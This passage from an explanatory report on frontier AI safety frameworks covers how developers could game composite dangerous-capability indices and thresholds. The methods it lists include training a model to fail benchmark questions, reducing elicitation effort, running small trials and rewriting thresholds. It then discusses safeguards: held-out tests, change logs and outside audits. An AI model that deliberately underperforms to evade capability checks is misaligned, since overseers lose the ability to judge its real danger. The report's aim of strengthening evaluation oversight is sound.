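The "at least two" rule flags A only because the evaluator happened to run two benchmarks that test similar knowledge. If the evaluator counts alarms by kind of evidence instead, A and B have one each.

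### How a developer could game a composite

A developer that faces extra costs above a threshold has a reason to keep its model's measured danger low. Usually developers want high benchmark scores, and on a dangerous capability test the incentive points the other way. Suppose the threshold on the equal-weight index is 0.58, and the index for model A is 0.60. The developer could get A below the threshold in several ways:

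- It could add a test on which A does badly. A fifth component with a score of 0.30 lowers the index to 0.54.
- It could train A to fail or refuse questions like those in the knowledge benchmark. Lowering that score from 0.95 to 0.85 brings the index to 0.575.
- It could drop a component on the grounds that it is saturated. Without the knowledge benchmark, the index is 0.48.
- It could put less effort into getting A's best performance out of it.

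Each of these steps can also have a legitimate reason. New tests are often improvements, saturated tests need replacing, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model is a real safety measure. But the index value alone does not show whether the model is safer or the calculation is more lenient.

Compensation makes an index especially easy to game, because the developer can work on whichever component is easiest to lower. To avoid triggering an "any" rule, the developer would have to bring every test below its threshold, but to avoid triggering an "all" rule, it would need to do so for only one test of its choice.

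A rule that counts only statistically significant gains can also fail when the trial is small. The earlier trial with 80 people per group would miss a true gain of 17 percentage points about 32% of the time, and one with 20 per group would miss it about 77% of the time. A developer could therefore make an alarm much less likely by running a smaller trial.

Developers can also change or remove their thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This sequence does not establish a motive, but fixed thresholds should prevent this situation.

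A change of wording can be harder to assess. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old wording referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording is more precise, but it also seems to set a higher bar. Anthropic could show whether it does by applying both wordings to the same model and publishing the two results.

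### Safeguards against gaming

Fixed rules for changes are the safeguard that takes the least effort. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and requires the developer to publish the change and a log of earlier versions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also contains an update and approval process. For a composite, such rules should cover the components, weights and scales as well as the threshold, and should require the developer to recalculate older models' results after each change.

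Such rules have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and vague thresholds make violations hard to prove. Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, developers must define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so they always have to set the next threshold before a model reaches it.

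The evidence that fixed rules work is mostly indirect. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions, and point out that without a change log outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat. But a strict rule can keep a bad threshold in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. Much of the text dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it, but the timing is awkward because OpenAI knew which of its models a new threshold would affect.

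Held-out tests, whose questions the developer never sees, make it harder to train a model to fail. If A's score fell by 10 points on the published questions but by 1 point on comparable hidden ones, the evaluator would suspect that the training had mostly changed A's answers to the test. The evaluator would then have to investigate, because such a gap can also have an innocent cause, as METR thought likely when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell once the public tasks were excluded. Somebody independent has to keep the hidden questions, since a developer that writes its own hidden test can still train on it.

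Outside auditors could check the choice of tests, the effort put into them and the calculation of the indicator. Developers promise little of this in their frameworks. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, committed to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic committed to roughly annual reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

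METR's pilot is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can add. METR says that access to unpublished information and internal models let it reach a conclusion without the caveats of its earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact details, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. An auditor with access guaranteed by law would have less reason to hold back.
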